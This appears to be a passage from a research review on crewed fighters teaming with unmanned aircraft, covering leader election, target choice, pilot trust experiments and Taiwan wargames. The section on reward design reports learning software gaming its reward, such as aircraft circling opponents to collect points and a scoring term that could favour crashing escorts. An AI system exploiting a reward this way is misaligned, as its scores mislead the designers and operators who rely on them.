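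But Wang and colleagues did not remove a commander to see how the others would respond. Another obstacle is that the language models took between 14 and 18 seconds on average to answer, even on a powerful desktop graphics card. That is at least 50 times as long as a typical Raft election between servers, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second would cover more than 3.5 kilometres in that time. Of these three studies, only the one by Zuo and colleagues tested whether a team could replace a lost leader.

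### Choosing whom to engage

In *Cooperative and Decentralized Decision-Making for Loyal Wingman UAVs* (2021), Giacomossi, Dias and colleagues simulated ten unmanned escorts protecting a lead drone and an area on the ground. Four attackers were in the air at a time, and a new one appeared whenever the escorts destroyed one. Each attacker chose at random among the lead drone, the area and the nearest escort, and flew straight at its target. The run ended when one attacker hit the lead drone, when five hit the area or when no escorts were left.

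All the escorts followed the same written rules, without a vote or an auction. When an attacker came close enough, an escort left the formation, fired at the attacker with one of two imaginary weapons, and returned. If the escort had no ammunition left, it rammed the attacker. Ground radars gave every escort the exact position and speed of everything.

Giacomossi and his co-authors first set two distances by hand: the size of the formation and the distance at which an escort gives chase. An optimisation program then searched for better values. The table gives averages over 500 runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

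| | Distances set by hand | Distances set by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers destroyed | 99.5 (8.5) | 102.1 (7.7) |
| Length of the run in seconds | 131.8 (13.6) | 167.6 (13.5) |
| Escorts left at the end | 1.73 (1.12) | 1.37 (0.87) |

The second reported result is an efficiency of about 93%. This is a percentage of 110, the number of attackers the team would destroy if all its 100 shots hit and each of the ten escorts then rammed one more. It is therefore not the percentage of attackers stopped, and a perfect score requires losing the whole team. The only baseline was the same set of rules with different distances, so the study can't show whether these rules are better than another method.

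*Cooperative Threat Engagement with Heterogeneous Drone Swarms* (2022), a follow-up by Giacomossi, Ricardo and colleagues, added a third dimension and more realistic flight. Four escorts faced two attackers that were 50% faster, and the simulation assumed perfect radar and communications. Two escorts sometimes worked together, one slowing an attacker and the other destroying it, although each was only following its own rules. The paper presents demonstrations and does not report how often the defence succeeded.

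In the follow-up study, a person flies the lead drone with a joystick and can call an escort back or give it a target. The escorts otherwise fire without the person's approval, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". Requiring a pilot to approve each attack ("human in the loop") would slow the escorts down, but neither study measured by how much.

In 2016, Ernest and colleagues described ALPHA, a program that controlled unmanned combat aircraft in simulated missions. Its rules used fuzzy logic, which works with degrees such as "fairly close" instead of sharp limits. A genetic algorithm developed these rules by varying them at random and keeping the versions that scored best. ALPHA became well known for beating a retired US Air Force pilot in a simulator.

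Reinforcement learning has since become the more common approach. *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-UAV Combat Using Leader-Follower Strategy* (Pang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how software trained this way defeated an active F-16 pilot in a simulated duel run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper applies reinforcement learning to teams, simulating fights between two sides of six F-16s with a detailed flight model. A top layer of software chooses whether to approach, attack or defend, and lower layers turn that choice into movements of the controls.

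Pang and colleagues divide the aircraft into leaders and followers. A follower takes its leader's behaviour into account and looks for the action with the best worst case, so that it still does reasonably well if the leader makes a poor choice. They report that their method beat opponents using four other learning methods in comparisons of 128 fights from random starting positions. With 128 fights, chance can move a win rate by up to about nine percentage points either way. The training lasted only 50 or 100 rounds, so the comparison may favour methods that learn quickly over methods that would do better with more training.

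They also compared three ways of choosing a target. Using a score that combined distance, position and the target's capability earned the highest reward. Choosing a target at random did better than choosing the nearest one, because flying at the nearest enemy can leave an aircraft exposed. The escorts in the two studies by Giacomossi and his co-authors always chose the nearest attacker in range. That rule may be good enough against attackers that don't shoot back, but it looks poor against fighters.

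If the operator is out of reach, software may also have to choose the aircraft's goals. *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat* (Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues, 2017) describes the Tactical Battle Manager, which the US Naval Research Laboratory developed for this purpose. The program picks a goal, plans how to reach it and predicts what will happen. If events turn out differently, it reconsiders the goal. In simulated combat, it significantly outperformed a program that followed a script written by experts.

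Software of this kind could help U3, U4 and U5 in the earlier partition choose whether to hold their position, search for the fighter or fly home, but it could not approve an attack.

### How a reward leads to sacrifice

The escorts that ram attackers follow a rule their designers wrote. The rule is easy to understand but crude. An escort that has run out of ammunition rams a nearby attacker, whatever the attacker is aiming at. Some attackers are heading for another escort, and ramming one of those loses one escort to save another. The rule also doesn't account for whether a more dangerous attack may follow, although in these simulations another attacker always follows.

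Software trained by reinforcement learning has no such rule unless somebody adds one. Whether it sacrifices aircraft depends on the reward. Suppose the whole team earns 10 points if the manned fighter survives and loses a fixed number of points for each unmanned aircraft shot down. As in the earlier example, an aircraft that protects the fighter has a 0.8 chance of being lost. The table shows how protecting the fighter changes the team's average reward when it greatly reduces the fighter's risk and when it hardly reduces it.

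| Points lost for each unmanned aircraft | Fighter's risk falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | Fighter's risk falls from 0.10 to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| 1 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −3.9 |

If losing an aircraft carries no penalty, training favours sacrifice in both cases, including the second, where the team probably loses an aircraft for almost no benefit. With a penalty of 5 points, training favours leaving the fighter unprotected even when it is at high risk. Either habit can develop without any instructions about sacrifice, and the designers may notice it only when they watch the results.

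What an aircraft learns also depends on who receives the points. Suppose each of the five aircraft gets a fifth of the team's 10 points but bears the whole 1-point penalty for its own loss. An aircraft that protects the fighter from the larger risk now gains 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points but loses 0.8, so it learns to stay away, even though protecting the fighter would have gained the team 2.2 points.

Giacomossi and colleagues (2021) provide a real example of a risky reward. Their optimisation program tried to maximise

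(attackers destroyed)² + 10 × seconds survived − 1,000 × escorts left.

The last term subtracts points for every escort still flying at the end, on the reasoning that the team didn't use its escorts well if any remain when the lead drone is hit. But the penalty is large, at 1,000 points per escort. The team gains as much by surviving another 100 seconds, and roughly as much by destroying 105 attackers instead of 100. If two runs last equally long and destroy the same number of attackers, the run that loses three more escorts scores 3,000 points higher.

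The average number of surviving escorts fell from 1.73 to 1.37, which is very unlikely to be due to chance over 500 runs. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the score rose by about 1,240 points with the program, and 360 of those points came from having fewer escorts left. That doesn't prove that the 1,000-point penalty for each surviving escort caused the losses. The team also survived longer and destroyed more attackers, and it would still have scored higher if each surviving escort had earned 1,000 points instead.

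The program could do little harm because it controlled only two distances. Learning software that controlled every movement might have learned to raise its score by crashing the remaining escorts just before the lead drone was hit. The stated aim of the 2022 follow-up is the opposite, to lose as few escorts as possible, although the rule about ramming remains.

Pang and his co-authors saw learning software exploit a reward in a less destructive way. Their aircraft earned points for a good position and distance relative to the enemy. Aircraft trained by two of the older methods often circled their opponents, collecting points without shooting anyone down, so their scores overstated how well they fought.

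In the same simulations, some followers acted as bait. One accelerated away on a fairly direct path, and an enemy chased it into range of the follower's teammates. The designers had not scripted the manoeuvre in detail, but they had given followers more aggressive ways of flying because followers were more expendable. The published results don't include the number of followers shot down while acting as bait. The win rate doesn't show these losses either, since a victory with one surviving aircraft counts the same as a victory with six.

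*RALLY* gives mixed evidence on whether a drone can protect its group by distracting a pursuer. In one run, a drone in the coordinator role placed itself between the pursuer and its group, and the pursuer turned away. Wang and his co-authors say the drone confused the pursuer. However, they had trained the pursuer to chase the nearest group of at least three, so it may have turned for another reason. When they added a separate decoy role for distracting the pursuer, the average reward fell and rewards varied more. They attribute this to the extra effort of coordinating four roles. The reward itself may have contributed, because it gives interference by the enemy a weight of 100 and completing the mission a weight of 10, which could discourage a drone from attracting the pursuer.

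Reinforcement learning can also make a team use up its aircraft too early. Most methods give later points less weight than immediate ones. Pang and his co-authors multiply the value of a point by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a point 60 steps away counts for 55% of its full value and a point 600 steps away for about 0.2%. Training like this barely rewards a team for saving an aircraft for a threat hundreds of steps away, even a more dangerous one. Setting the factor closer to 1 helps, but it usually makes training slower and less stable.

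Another difficulty is working out which aircraft earned a shared reward. *RALLY* estimates how much each drone's role is worth and combines the estimates so that a higher value for one drone can never lower the team's total. This makes learning easier, but it can't fully represent actions that are good only if a partner takes part, such as the earlier joint attack on H2. Protecting a fighter can be similar, since it may work only if the pilot turns the right way.

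None of these studies trained software specifically to give up an unmanned aircraft for a manned one. They show that scoring rules can encourage unwanted behaviour, but they do not estimate how often a trained team would sacrifice an aircraft wisely.

### From simulation to flight

Few of the studies cover more than one of the team's three decisions in any depth.

| Study | Loss of the leader | Choice of target | Sacrifice |
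|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Tested | Not included | Not included |
| *SwarmRaft* | Assumes a working leader | Not included | Not included |
| Wang and colleagues | Roles change, but no commander is removed | Areas to cover, not enemies to attack | One drone may have distracted the pursuer |
| Giacomossi and colleagues (2021) | Ends the run | Nearest attacker | Fixed rule for ramming |
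| Giacomossi and colleagues (2022) | Ends the mission | Nearest attacker, unless the human leader intervenes | Fixed rule for ramming |
| Pang and colleagues | Fixed roles, no replacement described | Scored by threat | Followers act as bait |

The simulations differ from real combat most obviously in their aircraft. The escorts in the 2021 and 2022 simulations weigh one kilogram and fly at up to two metres per second. They can stop in mid-air and wait for an attacker, whereas a jet has to keep moving. At 250 metres per second, a jet turning at five times the force of gravity has a turn radius of about 1.3 kilometres. The escorts in the 2022 study make five decisions a second and travel at most 40 centimetres between decisions, while a jet would travel 50 metres. A rule that works for the escorts could send a jet past its target before the jet began to turn.

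Pang and his co-authors avoid this problem by simulating F-16s, but some of their published settings conflict. One table limits the aircraft's coordinates to 1,000 metres and its speed along each axis to 50 metres per second, while the text sets a minimum altitude of three kilometres. *RALLY* also makes the pursuer twice as fast as the drones in its text but slower than them in its table of settings. Other researchers would have to find out which figures the programs used before repeating the tests.

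Most of the simulations also give the team better information than a real one would have. If every escort receives the same perfect radar picture, their estimates of an attacker's position never differ. *SwarmRaft* deals with false positions, but it assumes perfect communications. Zuo and his co-authors limit communications, but leave out the enemy and any errors in the messages. The two methods may work less well together than separately, because an aircraft that can't reach its neighbours also can't use them to check its position.

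The opponents are often predictable too. The attackers in the escort simulations pick targets at random, and none tries to find the coordinator or use up the team's ammunition before the main attack. The pursuer in *RALLY* learned its movements by trial and error, but the drones' language models receive a description of whom it will chase. An enemy who knew that a team used a follower as bait could ignore the bait. The opponents in the F-16 simulations learned their own tactics, but they learned them in the same simulated world and had no chance to adapt to the new method.

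Wang and his co-authors took one step towards real flight by connecting their software to the code of a working autopilot, which steered simulated quadcopters. Such a test can reveal commands that the autopilot can't carry out and faulty connections between programs, but not errors in the simulated aircraft or sensors, because the autopilot receives all its information from the simulator.

A fuller test would start a fight, remove the coordinator while it was protecting the fighter, and interrupt some of the radio links at the same time. It would report separately how often the fighter survived, how many unmanned aircraft the team lost, and how long the team had no coordinator. In the swarm Zuo and colleagues simulated, a slow election only leaves the followers without instructions for a while, but in a fight the same delay could let an attacker through, force the team to sacrifice a second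 aircraft, and leave it with too few members to elect a coordinator.

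## Experiments with pilots in simulators

Every plan for a mixed team gives the fighter pilot extra work. Besides flying, watching for threats and talking on the radio, the pilot has to direct several unmanned aircraft and approve their attacks. Researchers have used simulators to measure how well pilots cope, usually studying small groups.

### Flying and supervising at once

McMullen and Grass (2013), in *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, measured how supervising unmanned aircraft affects a pilot's own flying. They asked 34 F/A-18 aviators to stay close to a computer-controlled lead aircraft for three five-minute sessions. In the first session, the aviators only had to hold formation. In another, they also used a targeting camera to look for a tank, a task crews practise regularly. In the remaining session, they used a tablet to direct six unmanned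 aircraft. Two of these photographed four sites to find a missile battery, and the other four attacked it.

The aviators followed the lead aircraft at an average of 51 metres with no extra task, 73 metres with the camera and 86 metres with the tablet. McMullen and Grass discarded one aviator's results because he had not followed instructions. All but two of the other 33 fell farther back with the tablet than with no extra task. About a quarter of the aviators did not finish the tablet task. Aviators with more flying hours did not hold formation significantly better.

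The evidence that the tablet was harder than the camera is weaker. Three aviators averaged 200 metres or more behind the lead while using the tablet, and they account for about 70% of the difference between the two tasks. For the other 30, the average difference is about four metres. The tablet was also new to all the aviators. Directing unmanned aircraft may be no more distracting for most pilots than other cockpit work, but a few may lose their formation altogether. The distances are approximate because the simulator recordings were noisy, and McMullen and Grass smoothed them with limits they chose separately for each session.

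In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) describe a workload model from the Air Force Institute of Technology that predicts when a pilot will have too much to do. They built it from videos of an earlier experiment in which nine former military pilots each flew four engagements, commanding a fighter and three unmanned aircraft against four hostile aircraft. The model scores each task by how much seeing, hearing, thinking and movement it requires, and adds up the scores of tasks that the pilot does at the same time. A total above 60 means that the pilot can't do everything properly.

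The model's pilot has an average workload of 42 with three unmanned aircraft and 34 without them. In the run that Andrews and colleagues describe in detail, the workload passes 60 twice, each time when a radio message arrives. The message adds only 6.6 points, but the pilot is already flying, scanning the sky and checking whether an attack has worked. Without unmanned aircraft, the highest workload is 47.

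Among the single tasks, giving an unmanned aircraft a broad order scores 6.6, giving it a detailed one scores 7.3, and deciding whether to overrule it scores 11.2. A pilot who is only "on the loop" may therefore give fewer orders but still face demanding decisions.

Real workloads would probably be higher than the model predicts because it leaves out the physical strain of hard turns and some of the checks pilots make to keep track of events. It also assumes that all pilots are equally able. In the model, an average of 1.6 of the four hostile aircraft survive when the pilot has unmanned aircraft, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fights alone. This compares a side of four aircraft with a side of one, so it does not show how much the pilot's supervision contributed.

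Software could free some of the pilot's attention by flying the fighter. In Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), simulated software flew the participants' own aircraft through combat manoeuvres while they did other tasks. When a second system helped them divide their attention between the software and those tasks, they performed better, trusted the software more and reported less mental work. The participants had no team of unmanned aircraft to direct, so the experiment doesn't show how many they could have handled.

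### How many aircraft one pilot can follow

A pilot with good situational awareness knows where the aircraft are, what they are doing and what they are likely to do next. Pilots can lose this awareness when there are too many aircraft to follow, even if all of them are working properly.

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, has tried to reduce pilots' workload by letting them direct aircraft by task. The pilot tells an unmanned aircraft to fly to a point, investigate something or attack a target, and software works out the details. The university's announcement, *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"* (2019), describes trials with eight experienced Eurofighter and Tornado pilots. After a day and a half of briefing, each flew five missions with up to three unmanned combat aircraft and one swarm. The announcement reports comments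 from the pilots, one of whom joked that the only thing wrong with the system was that they could not have it the following week. It gives no measurements.

A later Munich experiment measured pilots' awareness directly. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness While Controlling Multiple UAVs*, tested five military helicopter pilots in a simulator. The pilots followed written instructions to assign 44 tasks to unmanned aircraft, starting with one aircraft and ending with seven. Occasionally they received a message to look at a particular aircraft on the map, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it.

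| Unmanned aircraft | Number of measurements | Median time to find the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 seconds |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 seconds |

Shillig and his co-authors conclude that awareness seemed to get worse with more than two aircraft, but they have too few figures to support a limit of two. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots were almost as fast with four aircraft as with two. The number of aircraft also rose as the session went on, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of practice or tiredness. The pilots did not have to fly during the test, so the times are weak evidence of what they could follow in combat.

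When pilots were unsure, they often looked first at the wrong aircraft, frequently the one they had dealt with most recently. On a map, this mistake delays the pilot by a fraction of a second, but if the pilot gives an order based on the same mistake, the wrong aircraft carries out the order.

None of these experiments establishes the maximum number of aircraft a pilot can direct. McMullen and Grass gave every aviator six, and every pilot in the earlier air combat experiment had three, so neither experiment could compare different numbers. The maximum probably also depends on how the pilot gives orders. For example, a pilot who can spare 30 seconds a minute for the unmanned aircraft can direct three if each needs ten of those seconds. If the pilot instead gives one order to the whole team and a coordinator divides up the work, adding a fourth or fifth aircraft takes much less of the pilot's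 time.

A coordinator can't approve attacks for the pilot. If five aircraft each request an attack in the same minute and each request takes eight seconds to check, the pilot needs 40 seconds but has only 30. Team-level autonomy therefore increases the number of aircraft a pilot can direct more than it increases the number of separate attacks the pilot can properly consider. Approving attacks on several hostile aircraft as a group would save time, but the pilot would examine each target less closely.

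### Trusting the aircraft too much or too little

Pilots who are short of time have to rely on reports from the unmanned aircraft. In their slides *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper link over-trust, or relying on an aircraft more than its performance justifies, to low situational awareness and a poor response when the human has to take over. They link under-trust, where a pilot ignores good advice or does work the aircraft could have done, to a higher workload.

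*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested how people react to good and bad advice. Half of the 28 participants were military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and the other half had almost never flown. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator and directed four unmanned aircraft from a tablet.

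Each mission contained five possible enemy air defence sites, some real and some decoys. Software combined the sensor data from the four unmanned aircraft into a confidence score for each site. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also look at each aircraft's data separately. After each decision, they found out whether they had been right. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them.

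| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations | Hostile boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | No |

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. The average was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, where the advice was good at least at first, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4. They also followed the advice more often in missions 2 and 3 and identified more of the sites correctly. In the other two missions they rightly became suspicious but still made more mistakes, since they could know the advice was unreliable without knowing the right answer.

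Trust did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3, although the last two recommendations in mission 3 were wrong. It also did not differ significantly between missions 1 and 4, although the advice in mission 1 improved. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first recommendations set the level of trust and that later changes had little effect. If they are right, participants trusted the software too much near the end of mission 3 and too little near the end of mission 1.

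However, the comparison uses averages over whole missions, and three of the five recommendations came before the change, so the averages would give more weight to the early advice even if trust had started to shift afterwards. Mission 3 also had one more correct recommendation than mission 1. A better test of first impressions would compare each person's ratings just before and well after the change.

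The link between trust and performance is also uncertain. The ratings during the missions did not correlate significantly with performance, although the paper's discussion lists them among the measures that did. Scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission correlated moderately with correct identification (0.41) and with following the advice (0.48). Good advice would raise both trust and performance, so these correlations do not show that trusting the aircraft more makes a pilot more effective.

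The hostile boats had little measurable effect. Participants who reported a higher workload performed worse in mission 1, but Scielzo and Lin found no such relationship in the other missions and suspect that avoiding the boats was too easy. The experiment therefore can't show how pilots would judge advice under real pressure. The researchers also wanted to find physical signs of trust, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the signal from the wrist sensors. The remaining heart data showed a statistically significant but very small change around the moments when participants learned whether they had been right.

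The pilots were more inclined to trust automation in general than the novices, scoring 3.96 out of 5 against 3.58. They were 17 years older on average, so the difference may not be due to flying experience. The paper does not report the two groups' performance separately, so it does not show whether experienced pilots are better at spotting misleading advice. CAE USA, the training and simulation company that employed both researchers, paid for the study.

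Advice that is wrong five times out of five is also easier to distrust than advice that is wrong one time in 50. Over-trust is most dangerous with the second kind, because a pilot who has seen 49 correct recommendations has good reason to accept the next one without checking. None of the four missions tested how pilots respond to advice that is rarely wrong.

#### One unreliable aircraft among several

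A fault in one aircraft might also lower the pilot's trust in the others, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Mator and Piper cite a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice in which errors by unreliable parts of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts. With a team of unmanned aircraft, a pilot might stop using four good aircraft because of one bad one.

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for the pull-down effect among fighter pilots. Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* (2024) describes their experiment. Thirteen experienced pilots each flew six simulated missions with four unmanned aircraft, one of which was unreliable in four missions. The pilots had to report any unusual behaviour and finally choose one aircraft to attack a ground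 target.

According to Mator and Piper's slides, which evidently describe the same experiment while its data were still being collected, the unreliable aircraft's fault was to lag behind in the formation and then correct itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. The pilots rated their trust and mental workload on seven-point scales.

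The unreliable aircraft did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the other three, but it required more mental effort. Giving the aircraft different names and supposedly different abilities had no significant effect. Lyons told Dolan that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to care which type they used.

The study had only 13 pilots, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is none. If a fault lowered trust in the other aircraft by an average of one point out of seven, and the drop had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between pilots, a standard test on 13 pilots would detect it nearly four times out of five. If the average drop were half a point, the test would miss it more than two times out of three. The result is therefore evidence against a large pull-down effect among experienced pilots, but the study could easily have missed a moderate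 one.

The fault was also mild. When an aircraft falls behind and catches up, the lapse is visible and harmless, and pilots can easily blame that aircraft alone. In the F-16 experiment, by contrast, the software merged data from four aircraft into one score. If U3 had a faulty sensor, the pilot would see only a bad recommendation unless he checked each aircraft's data. He could hardly confine his distrust to U3 without knowing that it had caused the error.

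### Choosing which aircraft takes the risk

*Evaluating Pilots' Autonomous Collaborative Platform Command Decisions* (Myers, 2025) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory experiment in which each pilot oversaw four unmanned aircraft in two 45-minute missions and picked one to attack each missile site. The aircraft began one mission with different amounts of fuel and weapons, and began the other identical but became different as they used up their supplies. The experiment was designed to show how those differences affect the pilot's choice, but Myers gives no results.

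More is known about how people share risk with a single unmanned partner. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested 60 university students and staff, not selected for flying experience. In a simple computer game, each participant controlled one aircraft and could give orders to another flown by software. The two aircraft had to identify targets, which was safe, and then identify the targets' weapons, which meant flying within range of those weapons. The software's aircraft could withstand more damage.

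One group of 20 first read a six-page description of the software, another practised with it for a round, and the third received only basic instructions. The first two groups were more likely to give the software's aircraft the dangerous work, especially in the first two of four rounds. The third group became more likely to do so as it gained experience. Knowing the software's strengths seems to have made people more willing to put its aircraft at risk.

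The game's scoring encouraged this. It deducted 400 points for losing the participant's own aircraft and 300 for losing the other, and it awarded up to 700 points for keeping the participant's own aircraft undamaged. Some of those who had read the description gave all the dangerous work to their partner, which produced reliable but unexceptional scores. The partner could not identify every weapon in time by itself, so the highest scorers had to accept some risk too. Average scores in the three groups were almost the same.

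Instead of delegating, seven participants steered their partner from point to point so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed the round. Under-trust does the most harm when, as here, a person does the machine's work and has too little attention left for their own. A fighter pilot who behaved like this could be in more danger with unmanned aircraft than without them.

None of these experiments had a pilot order, veto or watch the deliberate sacrifice of an unmanned aircraft to protect a manned one. Military laboratories may have run such tests without publishing them. McMullen and Grass came closest to showing pilots such losses, because their scenario always destroyed the first two attack aircraft a pilot sent. The pilots then had to send more against the same missile battery, and several sent aircraft in pairs. McMullen and Grass did not study how the pilots reacted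 to the losses, but their tablet recorded the time of every order to a tenth of a second, so repeating the experiment could show whether pilots hesitated before risking a third aircraft.

The decision to sacrifice an aircraft would be hard to reproduce even in a well-designed simulator test, because nobody is in danger. A pilot might approve a sacrifice readily in a simulator and hesitate in combat, or the reverse. TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen By Actually Flying With Them* reports that a US Navy tactics instructor thinks pilots must be able to trust such aircraft as much as human wingmen. To build that trust, they will need experience with real aircraft as well as simulated ones.

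### Telling the pilot about a new coordinator

None of the experiments replaced a coordinator during a mission, but their results suggest what the pilot would need to know. If U2 takes over from U1 and every aircraft keeps its task, a small change on the display is enough. A spoken announcement could do harm because, in the workload model, a radio message raises a pilot's workload from 55 points to 61.6, which is over the limit.

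The table gives a plausible division between news that can wait and news that can't, though nobody has tested it with pilots.

| Event | What the pilot needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| U2 replaces U1 and all tasks stay the same | U2 is now coordinator | At the next glance, without an alarm |
| The enemy shoots down U1 | The team has lost an aircraft, and which tasks it leaves uncovered | Immediately |
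| U2 proposes different targets | How the new plan differs from the one the pilot approved | Before the pilot approves any of it |
| U1 steps down because its sensors are faulty | Which earlier recommendations relied on U1 | Before any attack based on them |
| A partition cuts off U3, U4 and U5 | Which aircraft the pilot can no longer reach, and their last orders | Immediately |

Pilots may keep addressing U1 out of habit, just as the helicopter pilots looked first at the aircraft they had used last. The designers could avoid this by letting the pilot address the whole team and having software pass each order to the current coordinator. The pilot would then rarely need to know which aircraft that was. But if a missile threatened the fighter and he had to choose an aircraft to protect it, he might send U2 without realising that the team would lose its coordinator. The display should therefore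 show each aircraft's role next to any request to put it at risk.

Even good notices would be useless if the lead changed too often. At one change every two seconds, as in the earlier example, the pilot would get 30 notices a minute. A switching margin would prevent most of them.

If Scielzo and Lin are right about first impressions, a bad proposal from U2 just after it takes over as coordinator could make the pilot doubt good ones for the rest of the fight. Bad proposals are also most likely then, because U2 may not yet have the latest reports from the other aircraft. It might do better to continue the existing plan until it has them, unless a threat requires a change.

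The software can finish an election in a fraction of a second, but the pilot takes far longer to notice the result, understand it and decide what to do. Lyons and his colleagues allowed 20 seconds for reporting a visible fault, and a jet flying at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres in that time. The delay is most serious when the network is partitioned. If the pilot approved an attack by U4 just before the break, U4 may still carry it out, and a pilot unaware of the break may think there is still time to call it off.

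## Wargames and the combat record of expendable aircraft

A pilot may have seconds to decide whether to risk an unmanned aircraft. Planners face the same choice days or weeks earlier, when they decide which aircraft to send first and estimate how many will return. Wargames, in which experts play the commanders of opposing sides in an invented conflict, show how planners choose when losing an aircraft doesn't mean losing a crew.

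### Three games about Taiwan

*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes a wargame that the Mitchell Institute ran in July 2023 about a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2030. Planners, operators and engineers from the Air Force and defence companies formed three American teams. One had to suppress Chinese fighters and radar aircraft before an American strike, another to protect American tankers and radar aircraft, and the third to attack the air defences of Chinese warships. The teams could choose from existing aircraft and ten imaginary CCA designs, priced from $2 million to more than $40 million.

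For the first two days, the teams together asked for 562 CCAs. Of these, 402 were CCA-5s, which are about the size of a cruise missile, carry two air-to-air missiles and have no landing gear. The teams expected severe losses against intact Chinese defences, so they sent unmanned aircraft in first to make the defenders reveal their positions and waste missiles. For the next two weeks they relied more on reusable CCAs with larger weapon loads. In one plan, 24 of these flew with 12 manned fighters, partly to draw enemy fire away from the fighters. The Air Force's notional fleet has the same two-to-one ratio.

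No team chose either of the two designs that cost more than $40 million. The players thought that at such prices the Air Force might as well buy more F-35s, which are manned.

A second exercise, in 2024, examined whether the Air Force could supply plans like these. *Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) reports that three teams first planned a week of fighting without any limits on supplies, and logistics experts then worked out what the plans would need. The teams had asked for more than 145% of the expendable CCAs (those built for a single flight) that the institute assumed would exist in 2030. Two teams planned to use up their whole allotment, mostly in the first few days. One team also invented a decoy that would cost about $50,000 and asked for 2,000 of them.

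The plans could have exhausted the Air Force's stock of air-to-air missiles in the region in less than a week. Two teams therefore replaced some of their armed flights with decoy and jamming flights. The teams also thought that flying replacement CCAs to bases near Taiwan would be very risky once the fighting had begun, so they wanted to store them there beforehand.

The third game took place in June 2025 and was set in 2035. Gunzinger and Penney (2026), in *Rebuilding America's Air Force*, report that players from industry and the American, British, Australian and Japanese air forces formed two teams, each with a different version of the future US Air Force. Both teams began with most of their fighters and CCAs close to Taiwan. The institute estimated that the teams would lose more aircraft to Chinese missiles on the ground than in air combat. Both teams moved many aircraft farther away,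 but the longer distances meant each aircraft could fly less often.

An air force may therefore lose many of its attritable aircraft before it can use them to protect anyone. The two teams also held back some of their combat aircraft in case the war went on, just as a team of aircraft might save an unmanned one for a later threat.

Both teams in the 2025 game had large numbers of CCAs, so it did not test whether CCAs are useful. The teams differed mainly in their manned aircraft. One had 40 new F-47 fighters and about three times as many B-21 bombers as the other, which had no F-47s. Gunzinger told reporters that the players unanimously preferred the more modern force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. This preference was to be expected, because that force's designers had assumed a larger budget.

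### How much the games prove

In a 2023 wargame, three teams of experts with different tasks all chose to send cheap unmanned aircraft first, which suggests that the idea appeals to the kind of people who would plan a real campaign. The game did not test whether the aircraft would work as planned, because the organisers supplied their range, stealth and price. If CCA-5 had cost $45 million, the teams would probably have refused it too.

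The plans also assume that the enemy can't tell how each CCA is equipped and has to treat every one as a threat. Only tests against real sensors and experienced crews can show how often the enemy would be fooled, because players in a wargame can decide that it is.

*Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022), from the same institute, is more cautious. It warns that the technology is unproven in combat and quotes an Air Force operator who thought that, as something to take to war, it was "not much farther along than PowerPoint". Prototypes have flown since then, but none has been used in combat.

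The players' views on autonomy also changed between games. The organisers told them to expect jamming that would cut long-distance radio links near Taiwan. In a 2022 game, the players responded by asking for the highest possible level of autonomy, but in 2023 a similar group wanted "just enough" for each mission, which some hoped would save money and time.

One of the 2023 teams described its human controllers as "on the loop", but expected them to review sensor data before clearing the aircraft to attack. If each attack needs its own clearance, the controllers are in the loop. The team also discussed letting aircraft search for targets and attack alone, which it compared to launching a missile at an enemy beyond visual range. The comparison is weaker when the aircraft can search for a long time, because the situation may have changed since a human last checked.

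The games focused on numbers, bases and missions, and much less on how a group of CCAs would choose a coordinator or divide tasks. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* calls for more wargames about command and control, which would cover these questions.

Some participants had a commercial interest in the outcome of the 2024 exercise, which ended with a recommendation to buy expendable CCAs in the "high hundreds to low thousands". Robert Winkler and Curtis Wilson led two of the three teams. The Aviationist's *Wargame Shows How CCAs Could Take On China* (2025) identifies Winkler as a vice president of Kratos, which makes unmanned aircraft. Wilson was a senior director at General Atomics, the maker of the YFQ-42A, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Research Report Release* (2024). Their commercial interest doesn't make their judgement wrong, and people who build such aircraft know a lot about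 them. The institute also wants more manned fighters, so its games are little help to a government that can afford only one or the other.

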